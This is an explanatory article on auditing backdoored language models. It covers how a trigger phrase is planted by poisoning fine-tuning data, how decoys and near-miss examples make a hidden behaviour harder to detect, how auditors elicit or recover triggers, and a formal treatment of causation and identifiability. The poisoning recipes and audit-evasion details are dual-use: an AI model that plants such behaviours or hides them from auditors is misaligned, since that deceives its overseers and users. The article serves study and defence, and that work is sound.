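# When auditors can recover the actual cause of a planted model behavior

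## Planted behaviors, triggers and the auditor's task

A planted behavior is one that someone deliberately trained or wrote into a machine-learning model, usually to stay hidden until a chosen condition is met. Security researchers mostly call it a backdoor, sometimes a trojan. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first backdoor attack by poisoned training data to 2017, when Gu and colleagues presented BadNets. They added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and relabeled those pictures as one chosen class. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into that class. Language models are vulnerable to the same attack, with a word or phrase in place of the patch.

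An auditor is anyone who receives a suspect model and has to work out whether it has a hidden behavior, what triggers that behavior and where it came from. These are separate questions, but an answer to one can look a lot like an answer to another.

### How a model learns a hidden condition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words and fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller set of examples for a particular job.

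Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a model with about 360 million weights that learns to answer questions about capital cities. Users often include a guess, such as asking for the capital of Peru and suggesting Quito. The honest training examples give the right answer, Lima, whatever the user suggested. The implanter, meaning the person or group who plants the behavior, takes an eighth of the examples, writes "Quartz ledger:" in front of each question and replaces the correct answer with the user's suggestion.

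Fine-tuning treats the altered examples like any others. For each example, the training procedure compares the model's output with the answer in the training data and adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more probable. Most examples train the model to give the correct capital, but the altered ones, which are distinguished by their opening words, train it to give the user's suggestion. The weights can fit both groups only if the model's answer depends on those opening words. After training, the model answers "Lima" to the plain question and "Quito" to the same question with "Quartz ledger:" in front.

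That phrase is the intended trigger, the input condition that the implanter meant to activate the behavior. The payload is what the behavior produces, here agreement with a wrong suggestion. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the arrangement as a rule with two branches:

$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\ p^{b}(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

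Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $T$ the trigger; $p^{b}$ is the model's baseline behavior and $p^{t}$ the behavior the implanter wants. The rule is sharp, but a trained model's behavior need not be. Training examples specify what should happen only on the inputs they contain, so they don't settle what should happen after "Quartz ledger" without the colon, or after some other odd phrase.

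Implanters can narrow the gap with counterexamples. Khilar's training set includes decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which share a word with the trigger and come with correct answers. Such examples made a large difference in an experiment with a different payload. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts that would favor one particular politician, but only when the user already showed extreme views of that kind. In test conversations where that condition was absent, their mid-sized model withheld the behavior 98.5% of the time if its training had included near-miss conversations, and 78% of the time if it hadn't. The version trained without near misses also favored the wrong politician in 19% of the relevant tests, mostly people politically similar to the intended one.

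Lamerton and Roger's condition also shows that a trigger need not be a string of characters. An auditor could search exhaustively for a password and still miss a behavior that depends on what sort of person seems to be asking.

Altering training examples is one of several ways to plant a behavior. NIST calls it data poisoning, where an adversary controls part of the training data, and distinguishes it from model poisoning, where the adversary changes the model itself. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) studies a recent form of model poisoning. A general-purpose language model receives a target network's weights and an instruction in ordinary language, then edits the weights directly, so there are no poisoned examples to find afterwards.

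The implanter doesn't have to be the person who ran the training. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an adversary who trains a model and uploads it to an open repository, and another who puts poisoned data on web pages that a developer later collects. They also describe a well-meaning user who includes poisoned data by accident.

### Measuring whether a trigger works

Two numbers describe a planted behavior in nearly all of this literature. Attack success rate, as *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines it, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the output the attacker specified:

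$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{triggered inputs that yield the payload}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

The other number, often called clean accuracy, is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model answers correctly. Khilar measures each on 96 prompts. A working backdoor in the capital-city model has an attack success rate near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88, so an owner who tests the model on normal questions sees nothing odd.

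Neither number means much alone. If a model agreed with every suggestion from every user, any prefix would score 1.00 on it, even "Good morning:", so the score would not be evidence of a hidden condition. But the model's clean accuracy would be low, because it would fail the ordinary questions too.

Comparison with a baseline matters for a similar reason, since some prompts are leading enough to produce the payload even from an untampered model. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor both the politician's name and the activation condition, it drew loyal-looking behavior from their smallest trained model in 40% of audits and from the untrained version of that model in 70%.

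### Five tasks

People speak loosely of "finding the backdoor", and the phrase covers at least five different jobs.

| Task | What counts as success | In the capital-city model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The auditor correctly says whether anyone planted a behavior. | "Yes" for this model and "no" for an honestly trained one |
| Elicitation | The auditor finds at least one input, or change to an input, that produces the payload at or above a stated rate. | Any prefix that reliably brings agreement with wrong suggestions |
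| Exact recovery | The auditor names the intended trigger itself. | "Quartz ledger:" |
| Removal | The payload stops appearing, whichever trigger someone tries, and ordinary accuracy holds. | Lima with or without a prefix |
| Attribution | The auditor correctly identifies where the behavior came from: the responsible examples or edits, and the person behind them. | The altered examples and whoever wrote them |

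Elicitation and exact recovery are the pair that writers most often confuse. Any input or input change that produces the behavior at or above the stated rate is a working trigger, and one that the implanter did not choose is an unintended trigger. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, call the task functional recovery and define success purely by the rate, so finding the planted phrase counts no more than finding any other working trigger.

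Older terminology distinguishes less carefully between recovering the attacker's trigger and finding any input that elicits the behavior. NIST describes a family of defenses called "trigger reconstruction", which aim to rebuild the trigger that the attacker used. But NeuralCleanse, the pioneering method in that family, searches for the pattern most likely to cause reliable misclassification, whether or not it is the attacker's trigger.

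An auditor can also recover the exact trigger without eliciting the behavior. If they obtain the fine-tuning file, they can read "Quartz ledger:" in the altered examples without running the model. A statistical test on the weights may flag a model as tampered with but not identify the trigger.

Khilar argues that recovery implies detection, since an auditor can verify a candidate phrase by trying it. That holds for the phrase the implanter chose, but if an arbitrary phrase works, the auditor still doesn't know whether somebody planted it.

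An auditor can try to remove a planted behavior without knowing its trigger, for instance by retraining the model on clean data, but it is then hard to confirm that the behavior is gone. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that in earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, several kinds of safety training failed to remove planted behaviors, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave, made them harder to detect. An auditor who knows only one working trigger can check that it has stopped working, but the intended trigger may still work.

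Attribution requires knowing how a behavior got into the model, which the model's current behavior rarely shows. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which starts from an attack noticed in deployment and traces it back to the malicious training samples. Even a perfect trace identifies only the data, and linking the data to a person takes other evidence, such as records of who supplied the file.

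### What the auditor has to work with

An auditor with the least access can only type prompts and read the answers. This makes the capital-city model's trigger hard to find. The phrase "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences to try. A wrong guess usually returns "Lima", and a guess close to the trigger may return the same answer.

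Output probabilities help the auditor because they can change even when the model's answer doesn't. Suppose some prefix raises the probability of "Quito" from 1% to 5%. The model still answers "Lima", but the auditor now has a reason to try similar prefixes. Published search methods differ in whether they use these probabilities. Hwang and Seok note that B3D assumes access to class probabilities, while AEVA uses only the final label.

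An auditor who has a model's weights can run the model privately, inspect or alter its activations, and compute gradients, which measure how small changes would affect the output. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of test models with planted behaviors, gives its automated investigator tools of this kind as well as tools that only prompt the model and sample its responses.

An auditor who has the base model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's to isolate what fine-tuning changed, which can't be done with the suspect's weights alone. Training data is even more direct evidence if the behavior came from data, because the auditor can look for examples with wrong answers and see what they have in common.

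These positions are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but papers define the terms differently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) define grey-box access as a partial view of the model's internals, including output probabilities and some activations. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) use the term for access to logs, prompts and other deployment records, but not to the model's internals. They also count training data as part of white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of disclosure. It is safer to list the items the auditor holds, especially since, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge, real access comes in fragments, such as weights without the training data.

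Outside auditors of leading commercial models rarely if ever receive training data or model internals, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Charnock and colleagues add that these auditors often get days rather than weeks to work, and that methods that examine only a model's outputs have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors.

An auditor's success depends on prior knowledge as well as access. Lamerton and Roger gave their auditors access only to the model's outputs and varied what they knew in advance. Auditors who knew only that models can have hidden objectives, or secret loyalties, found nothing with any of five prompting techniques. Those who also knew the activation condition still found nothing, perhaps because it is hard to imitate extreme views favoring a politician without knowing which one. Once auditors knew the name, the same techniques sometimes succeeded, though the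 best success rate was only 17% of attempts. Side information means everything an auditor has beyond the suspect model itself, such as a name, a known payload, the base model or a few triggered inputs.

### A different phrase that also works

Suppose an auditor receives the capital-city model with no side information and tries prefixes for a week. The auditor still doesn't know about "Quartz ledger:" but has found that "Marble register:" makes the model agree with the user's wrong suggestion on 94 of 96 test questions. Without "Marble register:", the model answers most of the same questions correctly.

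An auditor could realistically find an input that sets off the behavior but isn't the exact planted trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of a planted five-token trigger and found that in one small model a single token set off the behavior about half the time. Results varied among larger models, some of which responded to phrases with a similar meaning. Khilar suspects that training in one trigger generally makes its near variants work too, and so calls the recovered token "trigger-equivalent".

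"Marble register:" is further from the planted phrase than a fragment of it would be, and several histories could explain why the model responds to it. The implanter may have trained on "Quartz ledger:" alone, and the model may respond to any phrase that sounds like a label on an old account book. The implanter may have planted two phrases, of which the auditor has found one. Or perhaps nobody planted this behavior, and ordinary fine-tuning left the model easily swayed by official-sounding openings. Each history fits the same 94 answers, so the auditor can't tell from them which one is true.

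## Four things that "the cause" can mean

When an auditor asks what caused the capital-city model to answer "Quito", at least four different things could count as the answer:

- The intended trigger is the condition that the implanter meant to activate the payload.
- The data regularity is a feature that all the altered training examples share and the other examples lack.
- The learned condition is the rule that the trained model in fact follows in deciding when to produce the payload.
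- The mechanism is the set of parts inside the network, and the steps they carry out, that apply this rule and produce the payload.

The four are facts about different things, and an auditor finds them in different ways. They are easy to treat as one because, if everything goes to plan, "Quartz ledger:" is part of all four. The intended trigger is a fact about a person, and the best evidence for it may be a message or a notebook. The data regularity is in the training file. The auditor has to run the model on many inputs to find the learned condition, and has to examine and intervene on its internal parts to find the mechanism.

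Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a way to measure how far the learned condition departs from the intended trigger. Let $V(x)=1$ if the input $x$ meets the implanter's condition, and let $B(x)=1$ if the model produces the payload on $x$. The two can disagree in two ways:

$$\varepsilon_1=\Pr[B(x)=0\mid V(x)=1],\qquad \varepsilon_0=\Pr[B(x)=1\mid V(x)=0]$$

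Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload does not appear, so the attack success rate is $1-\varepsilon_1$, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the share of untriggered inputs on which the payload appears anyway. Kaneko calls $V$ the verifier. When both error rates are close to zero, the learned condition is nearly the same rule as $V$, and "the cause" can refer to either with little confusion. But both rates are averages over a particular range of inputs, and a model with almost no errors on one range can have many on another.

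### How they come apart

Suppose a typo in the script that alters the training examples makes each one begin with "Quartz leger:". The model learns the misspelled phrase. The implanter, unaware of the typo, types the correct spelling and gets "Lima". An auditor who reads the training file and reports "Quartz leger:" is right about the data and the model but wrong about what the implanter intended.

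The implanter's intention and the training data can differ by much more than a missing letter. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* trained a model on the goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When a user told this model that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the bad Terminator. The model learned both the trigger and the behavior by generalizing, so an auditor could read the whole training file without finding an example of either. An implanter who edits the weights directly leaves no regularity in the data.

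The data and the learned condition can also differ, because altered examples usually have more than one thing in common. Suppose the honest examples end in a full stop, as in "I think the answer is Quito but I'm not sure." The implanter writes the altered examples with "Quartz ledger:" at the front and, out of habit, ends each one with a question mark. Two rules now fit the training file perfectly, "agree if the message begins with 'Quartz ledger:'" and "agree if the message ends in a question mark". Training rewards both equally, and the model happens to learn the second.

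This model answers "Lima" to a message that has the secret phrase and a full stop. It answers "Quito" to an ordinary message that ends in a question mark. The implanter may never notice, because they test the trigger on messages typed in their own style and get an attack success rate of 1.00. The owner may not notice either if their test questions end in full stops. Both of Kaneko's error rates are zero on messages like those in the training file. If the phrase and the question mark each appear in half the messages, independently, both rates are one half, and the secret phrase has no influence on the answer.

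Decoys such as "Basalt ledger:" would have prevented this only if they too ended in a question mark.

Lelle (2026) reports something close to this in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Lelle trained adapters, small files of weight changes that users add to a base model, to label prompts as malicious or benign. The planted trigger was the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", written like a citation of an internet standard. Lelle put it in front of 25 malicious prompts and labeled them benign. An adapter for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model learned to respond to "RFC". Citations of other RFC documents set off the payload 92% of the time, while citations of other standards in the same form did so 20% of the time.

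Lelle used the same recipe on Llama 3.2, a model with 1 billion parameters, and got a different rule. In the two of three adapters where the attack took hold properly, the model had learned to respond to the opening token "per". Prefixes that began with those letters worked 84–90% of the time on average, against 6–10% for the rest. The meaningless phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked 85–90% of the time, while the planted citation in capital letters, though much closer to what the implanter wanted, worked only 5–8% of the time. The same intention and the same kind of altered data thus produced two different learned conditions, neither of which matched the one Lelle had written down.

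The mechanism can vary even when the other three stay fixed. Two training runs on the same file could produce models that give identical answers to every prompt but recognize the phrase differently. One model might use a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, while the other has two heads, either of which is enough. Switching off one of these heads would then remove the behavior from the first model but not from the second. Different files might also produce the same mechanism. A file built around "Quartz ledger:" and one built around "Onyx ledger:" might both produce the same internal detector for "ledger", so even a perfect account of the mechanism would not reveal which file the implanter used.

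Real networks seem to have a lot of this redundancy. In a 32-layer model, Khilar found no block of four layers that the planted behavior needed, although it did need the first eight layers together.

### What caused this particular answer

The learned condition describes how the model behaves in general, but after an incident, people usually want to know what caused one particular output. Philosophers make the same distinction about causes of every kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) contrasts "the drought caused the famine", which is about particular events, with "drowsy driving causes crashes", which is about kinds of event. Philosophers call causation between particular events actual or token causation.

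The usual starting point is the but-for test, also standard in law, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test works well on a simple prompt. If a user sends "Quartz ledger:" with a question about Peru and gets "Quito", but gets "Lima" after removing the phrase, then the phrase caused the answer. By the same test, "Marble register:", which nobody planted, is the cause in a prompt where it is the only trigger. An unintended trigger can therefore be the actual cause of an output in the fullest sense.

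Suppose that a prompt contains both "Quartz ledger:" and "Marble register:", and that either phrase would have been enough to make the model answer "Quito". If the auditor removes one phrase, the model still answers "Quito" because of the other. The answer changes to "Lima" only when the auditor removes both. Neither phrase passes the but-for test, so the test implies that neither caused the answer, but that account must be incomplete. Philosophers call this situation overdetermination.

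The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that deals with such cases, and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. It describes a situation by variables and by equations that give each variable's value in terms of the others. To intervene on a variable is to replace its equation with a fixed value and then work out what follows. For the double prompt, let $Q=1$ if "Quartz ledger:" is present, $R=1$ if "Marble register:" is present, and $A=1$ if the model agrees with the wrong suggestion. The equation for the answer is

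$$A=Q\lor R$$

which means that the model agrees if either phrase is present. In the actual prompt all three variables equal 1.

In the 2015 version, a set of variables $X$ with actual values $x$ is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. $X$ really did have the values $x$, and the outcome really did occur.
2. There are some other values $x'$ for $X$, and some set $W$ of other variables (possibly empty), such that the outcome would not have occurred if $X$ had taken the values $x'$ while $W$ stayed at its actual values.
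3. $X$ contains nothing superfluous: no smaller part of it meets the other two conditions.

Condition 2 is the but-for test, except that the auditor may freeze other parts of the situation, $W$, as they actually were. If $W$ is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test.

Setting $Q$ alone to 0 leaves $A=1$, even with $R$ frozen at its actual value of 1, so $Q$ alone is not a cause. By symmetry, neither is $R$ alone. Setting both to 0 gives $A=0$, and the pair $\{Q,R\}$ satisfies condition 3 because neither variable is enough by itself. The cause of the answer is therefore the two phrases together, and Halpern calls each phrase part of a cause.

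Other definitions describe the same facts differently. The 2001 and 2005 versions also let the auditor set $W$ to values it did not actually have, subject to a further condition that screens out spurious causes. An auditor may then imagine the prompt without "Marble register:", find that the behavior depends on "Quartz ledger:", and call that phrase a cause by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* keeps Halpern's later test but calls each member of the minimal set an "actual cause". A rival family of definitions, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) summarizes, counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is enough for the outcome. Each phrase passes that test as well, since each is enough alone.

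These are mostly differences in labeling, but the next one matters in practice. In Halpern's best-known example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Most people say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, even though it would have broken without her. This is called preemption, where one cause produces an effect before another can.

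The double prompt might work in the same way. Suppose the network has an internal detector for each phrase, and the quartz detector, when active, shuts off the marble detector. All four combinations of phrases still give the same answers. But now the auditor can freeze the marble detector at its actual value, which is off, and remove "Quartz ledger:". The answer becomes "Lima". By Halpern's definition, "Quartz ledger:" is now a cause by itself, and "Marble register:" isn't part of one. Prompting alone would not distinguish this model from one in which both detectors fire together, so the auditor has to intervene on the activations.

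Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers have already found preemption inside language models. Backup heads contribute little until another attention head is disabled, and then take over its function. An investigator who disables one component at a time will find the main head and miss the backup. Mueller adds that nobody had yet shown strict overdetermination among the internal components of a large language model, where several components act at once and each is enough to produce the effect.

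The verdict also depends on which variables the auditor includes. Halpern accepts this, arguing that including a mechanism in the model suggests people care how the outcome came about as well as whether it did. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) discusses a counterexample by Rosenberg and Glymour in which a gang kills someone on its leader's orders, and Halpern's definition makes the leader the only cause of the death. A prompt can have the same structure. If software adds "Marble register:" to every message that contains the planted phrase "Quartz ledger:", then removing the planted phrase removes both, so it counts as the only cause even though the model received two sufficient triggers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, no existing definition matches intuition in every case. An incident report is easier to defend if it gives the model's answer to all four versions of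 the prompt and then defines "cause".

The equations above are deterministic, but language models' output is often partly random. An auditor who can fix the random seed can treat it as part of the background and apply the definition unchanged.

### Elicitation and exact recovery are independent

None of these definitions tells an auditor which phrase the implanter chose, and neither does the discovery of one that works.

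Hwang and Seok define the set of working triggers for a model $f$ as

$$\mathcal{F}_\tau(f)=\{z : g_f(z)\ge\tau\}$$

where $g_f(z)$ is the attack success rate of a candidate trigger $z$ and $\tau$ is the stated threshold. Write $z^*$ for the intended trigger and $\hat z$ for the auditor's answer. Elicitation means that $\hat z$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}_\tau(f)$, and exact recovery means that $\hat z=z^*$. Neither statement implies the other, because the working set may contain things besides $z^*$ and may not contain $z^*$ at all. All four combinations are possible:

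| | The answer is the intended trigger | The answer is something else |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer works** | "Quartz ledger:", in a model that learned it | "Marble register:", in a model that responds to it |
| **The answer doesn't work** | "Quartz ledger:", read from the training file of the model that learned the question mark | "Basalt ledger:", a decoy that the auditor mistook for the trigger |

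*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (andrq, Hua and colleagues, 2025) contains a real example of the top-right cell, in which complaints about a stressful finance job set off a behavior that Hua had meant to attach to working from home with slow wifi. The bottom-left cell is less familiar but plausible. Later training may gradually remove a planted behavior while the training file stays on disk. An implanter can also accidentally break the behavior they planted, as some of Khilar's simulated attackers did while trying to hide a backdoor from a scan of the weights.

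Exact recovery implies elicitation if the planted trigger works. Elicitation implies exact recovery if the planted trigger works and no other trigger does. Hwang and Seok built a family of models that each have exactly one working trigger, shared with no other model, so an auditor who finds the trigger has also identified the model. They then changed the family so that each model has two working triggers and shares each of them with a neighbor. An auditor can then elicit the behavior without knowing which of two models they have.

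### The objection that only the learned condition matters

After training, the model's weights and input determine what it does, and the implanter's intentions have no further effect. One could conclude that an auditor should find the condition the model learned and not worry about the planted phrase.

Work on defenses provides good support for this. Kaneko argues that blocking individual triggers fails when the learned condition is rich, such as a style of writing, because an attacker who knows the rule can produce a new trigger for each one the defender blocks. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) makes a related point about classifiers. It treats the backdoor as a region in the space of the network's internal features, and defines an alternative trigger as any other change to the input that moves those features into the same region. The planted trigger is then one of several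 that activate the backdoor, and the others still work after it is blocked.

The objection is largely correct for someone deciding whether to deploy a model. If they knew the learned condition completely, they could predict every appearance of the payload without knowing what the implanter wanted. But nobody can test every input, so they won't know the condition completely. This is one reason to also study the mechanism, which may indicate how the model will behave on untested inputs or whether the behavior is likely to survive further training.

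Attribution is a separate question from what condition the model learned. A second model might also agree with any message ending in a question mark, but only because a careless clerk copied users' wrong guesses into the answer column of some examples that happened to end that way. The two models can have exactly the same learned condition, even though one was sabotaged and the other was the result of a mistake. They differ in the intention behind them and the traces it left in the data. "Quartz ledger:" is such a trace, even though the model ignores it. Investigators who found that phrase in other files from the same supplier would have a serious lead, which question marks can't provide because they appear in everybody's files.

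People who grade audit methods need the intended trigger too. Suppose they use one of Lelle's Llama adapters as a test, with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as the answer key. An auditor reports that the adapter passes nearly anything beginning with "per". This answer is wrong according to the key, although it describes the adapter better than the key does. The auditor would do well if the graders instead scored answers by whether they work, or by how well they predict the adapter's behavior on new prompts. But the graders would still need the key to find out that the adapter had learned something other than the trigger Lelle intended, since they can't calculate $\varepsilon_1$ or $\varepsilon_0$ without knowing $V$.

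## When the evidence determines the trigger: identifiability and inverse problems

To find the intended trigger, an auditor has to reason backward from the trained model to the phrase the implanter chose. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (Bednarski and Roith, 2025) describes it as finding an unknown quantity $u$ from data $f$, where a process $A$ turns $u$ into $f$, so that $f=Au$. In a CT scan, $u$ is the density at each point in the body, $A$ is the passage of X-rays through it, and $f$ is how much the rays weaken along each line.

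For a planted behavior, the forward process is

$$f=G(z^*,\pi,D,r)$$

where $f$ is the trained model, $z^*$ the intended trigger, $\pi$ the payload, $D$ the rest of the training data and $r$ the random seed, which fixes accidents such as the order of the training examples. Because the seed varies, one trigger can lead to many slightly different models. Each trigger $z$ therefore corresponds to a probability distribution over models, $P_z$. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, describe planting in much the same way, as a partly random training algorithm that turns poisoned data into a list of weights.

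The auditor wants to recover only $z^*$ but usually doesn't know $\pi$, $D$ or $r$ either, and may see only part of $f$, such as its answers to a few hundred prompts.

### When evidence settles the answer

More evidence of the same kind reduces statistical imprecision, which comes from having a limited sample, but it doesn't resolve an identification problem, which would remain even if the sample were infinite. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with first formalizing this distinction in 1949. To check for an identification problem, Koopmans imagined an investigator who knows the exact probability distribution of the observations and asked whether that would be enough to work out the answer.

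The intended trigger is identifiable from a given kind of evidence if any two different triggers would lead to different distributions of that evidence:

$$z\neq z' \;\Rightarrow\; P_z\neq P_{z'}$$

Here $P_z$ is the distribution of what the auditor observes. If the payload and data are also unknown, the requirement is stricter, because no choice of payload and data for one trigger may produce the same distribution as any choice for another.

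Identifiability also depends on which possibilities the auditor considers. *Neural operators solve inverse problems for constitutive model discovery*, a 2026 paper on inferring material properties from measurements, calls a material model identifiable "within the training class" if no other model in that class produces the same observation. An auditor who considers only two candidate trigger phrases may easily tell them apart, but will miss the actual trigger if the implanter used a third.

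Sometimes the evidence determines part of the trigger exactly and leaves the rest open. Suppose a developer's software converts all text to lower case, both before training and before the model reads a prompt. "Quartz ledger:" and "QUARTZ LEDGER:" then produce the same training file and the same distribution of models. The auditor may be able to recover the words but not the capitalization. The trigger is identifiable up to an equivalence class, a group of answers that the evidence cannot separate. Bednarski and Roith give an example from physics, where a detector records only the intensity of a scattered wave. Moving the object sideways leaves that intensity unchanged, so the measurement can't determine the object's position. Researchers who look for circuits inside a network have a similar difficulty.

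Two triggers can both work in a model without being equivalent in this sense. "Marble register:" may work in a model trained on "Quartz ledger:", but training on "Marble register:" instead would probably have produced different weights. To judge equivalence, the auditor has to compare the models that training on each trigger would have produced, not just test both triggers in one model.

### The identified set

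Evidence that doesn't single out one answer may still rule out most answers. The identified set contains all the answers compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions. Economists call a quantity partially identified when this set is smaller than the full range of possibilities but larger than a single point.

Manski's main example is missing data, which auditors also meet. Suppose an auditor tests a prefix through a service whose safety filter withholds 20% of the model's answers. The payload appears in 90% of the answers that come through. If $s$ is the unknown share of withheld answers that contain the payload, the attack success rate is

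$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times s$$

Since $s$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the rate is between 0.72 and 0.92. With a threshold of 0.8, the auditor can't tell whether this is a working trigger. More prompts wouldn't help, because the filter would withhold a fifth of those answers too.

A safety filter is probably more likely to withhold the payload than an innocent answer, so the auditor can assume that the payload is at least as common among the withheld answers as among the rest. This gives a range of 0.90 to 0.92, which is enough to put the prefix above the threshold. The stronger assumption that the filter withholds answers at random would give a rate of exactly 0.90, but it is less believable. Stronger assumptions generally give sharper but less credible conclusions, a tradeoff Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

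Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recommends starting with the set of answers the data alone allow, then adding assumptions and reporting how each one changes the set. For the intended trigger, the identified set is usually a list of phrases. An auditor who knows that "Quartz ledger:" and "Marble register:" both work might start with four possibilities: someone planted the first, the second, both or neither. If the auditor assumes that someone planted exactly one, two possibilities remain. The list would be longer if the auditor also allowed for untried phrases or for an intended trigger that never worked.

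Molinari also distinguishes the sharp identification region, which contains only the answers that fit, from an outer region, which contains those answers and perhaps others. Outer regions are often easier to calculate. An auditor who has used only some of the evidence has an outer region, so a long list of candidates may mean only that the analysis is unfinished.

### Existence, uniqueness and stability

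Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if it meets three conditions:

1. A solution exists for any data that might arrive.
2. There is only one solution.
3. Small changes in the data lead to only small changes in the solution.

The idea of a well-posed problem goes back to a 1902 paper by the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard. Most practical inverse problems are ill-posed, as Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025) note in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*, although Hadamard believed that only problems motivated by physical reality are well-posed, according to *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009). An audit can fail on any of the three conditions for well-posedness.

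Existence fails when the auditor's search excludes the true answer. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) mostly assumes that the attacker adds a fixed pattern to an image and that the defender knows this, although it also offers a detector for other kinds of attack. If the attacker rotated the image instead, no pattern the defender could try would be correct. Similarly, a search for four-token phrases can't return the trigger that Lamerton and Roger planted, which depends on the user's political views. Such a search still returns its best candidate, so the auditor may not notice that the true answer was excluded.

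The evidence does not determine a unique trigger when several patterns fit it equally well. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a search, run on 16 test images at a time, extracted several trigger patterns from classifiers trained on poisoned pictures of house numbers. The adversary had not intended these patterns. An auditor who accepted any pattern that sets off the payload would have had several solutions.

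Instability is easiest to see in differentiation, the calculation of a curve's slope. Adding a ripple 0.001 high that repeats 1,000 times across a curve of length 1 leaves the curve looking the same but changes its slope by up to $2\pi\times1{,}000\times0.001\approx6.3$. Bednarski and Roith point out that a linear problem with finitely many unknowns is always stable in the strict sense, but that small errors can still have large effects.

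Even when an auditor chooses from a finite vocabulary of triggers, a few changed answers can change the reported trigger completely. Suppose an auditor tests two prefixes on 96 questions each and reports the one that works more often. One has a true success rate of 99% and the other 98%. If the results vary independently from question to question, the worse prefix will get the higher score in about 18% of audits, and the two will tie in about a fifth. With 2,000 questions, the worse prefix would come out ahead less than 1% of the time, but no number of questions would identify the trigger if several candidates predicted the same answers.

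### What a preference for short triggers does

The usual response to an ill-posed problem is regularization, which means adding a preference among answers. Suppose someone chose two numbers, and an investigator has to name them knowing only that they add up to 10. A common rule picks the pair with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squares), which is 5 and 5. The rule always gives this answer, but the original numbers may have been 9 and 1.

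In trigger search, the preference is typically for something short, small or fluent. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, explains that NeuralCleanse looks for a change to the input that produces each possible label and then selects the smallest. A later method, TABOR, adds further penalties intended to make the reconstructed trigger more faithful. A search of this kind for text might minimize

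$$\bigl[1-g_f(z)\bigr]+\alpha J(z)$$

where $g_f(z)$ is the attack success rate, $J(z)$ is the length of the phrase in tokens, and the auditor chooses $\alpha$ to set the penalty per token.

Suppose "Quartz ledger:" has four tokens and works 99% of the time, while "ledger" has one token and works 97% of the time. The full phrase scores $0.01+4\alpha$ and the fragment scores $0.03+\alpha$. The search returns the full phrase if $\alpha$ is below about 0.0067 and the fragment if it is above. The auditor picks $\alpha$, so the same model and evidence can give either answer.

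This does no harm if the auditor only wants to elicit the behavior, and regularization can also make an answer less sensitive to noise. But to recover the exact trigger, the auditor needs separate justification for the preference. Bednarski and Roith show that a penalty can play the same role as a prior, the probability an investigator gives each answer before seeing the data. Under that reading, an auditor who penalizes long phrases is assuming that implanters seldom choose them.

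People have long disputed whether simple explanations are more likely to be true. The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that they are, but Manski, who quotes him, says he knows of no serious foundation for the belief. Manski's criticism has less force here than in physics, because triggers are chosen by people, who have habits. A survey of known attacks could support a prior that favors short phrases. But an implanter who expects auditors to look for short, fluent phrases can choose a long, garbled one.

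A neural network trained to name triggers would also be biased toward some answers, though the bias would be harder to see. *Neural operators solve inverse problems for constitutive model discovery* explains that when several answers fit, the prediction depends on the training examples, the range of answers the network can express and how training scores errors. With squared error, the best prediction is an average of the possible answers. If a patch was equally likely to be in the left or the right corner of an image, the network would wrongly place it in the middle.

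### Three possible implants

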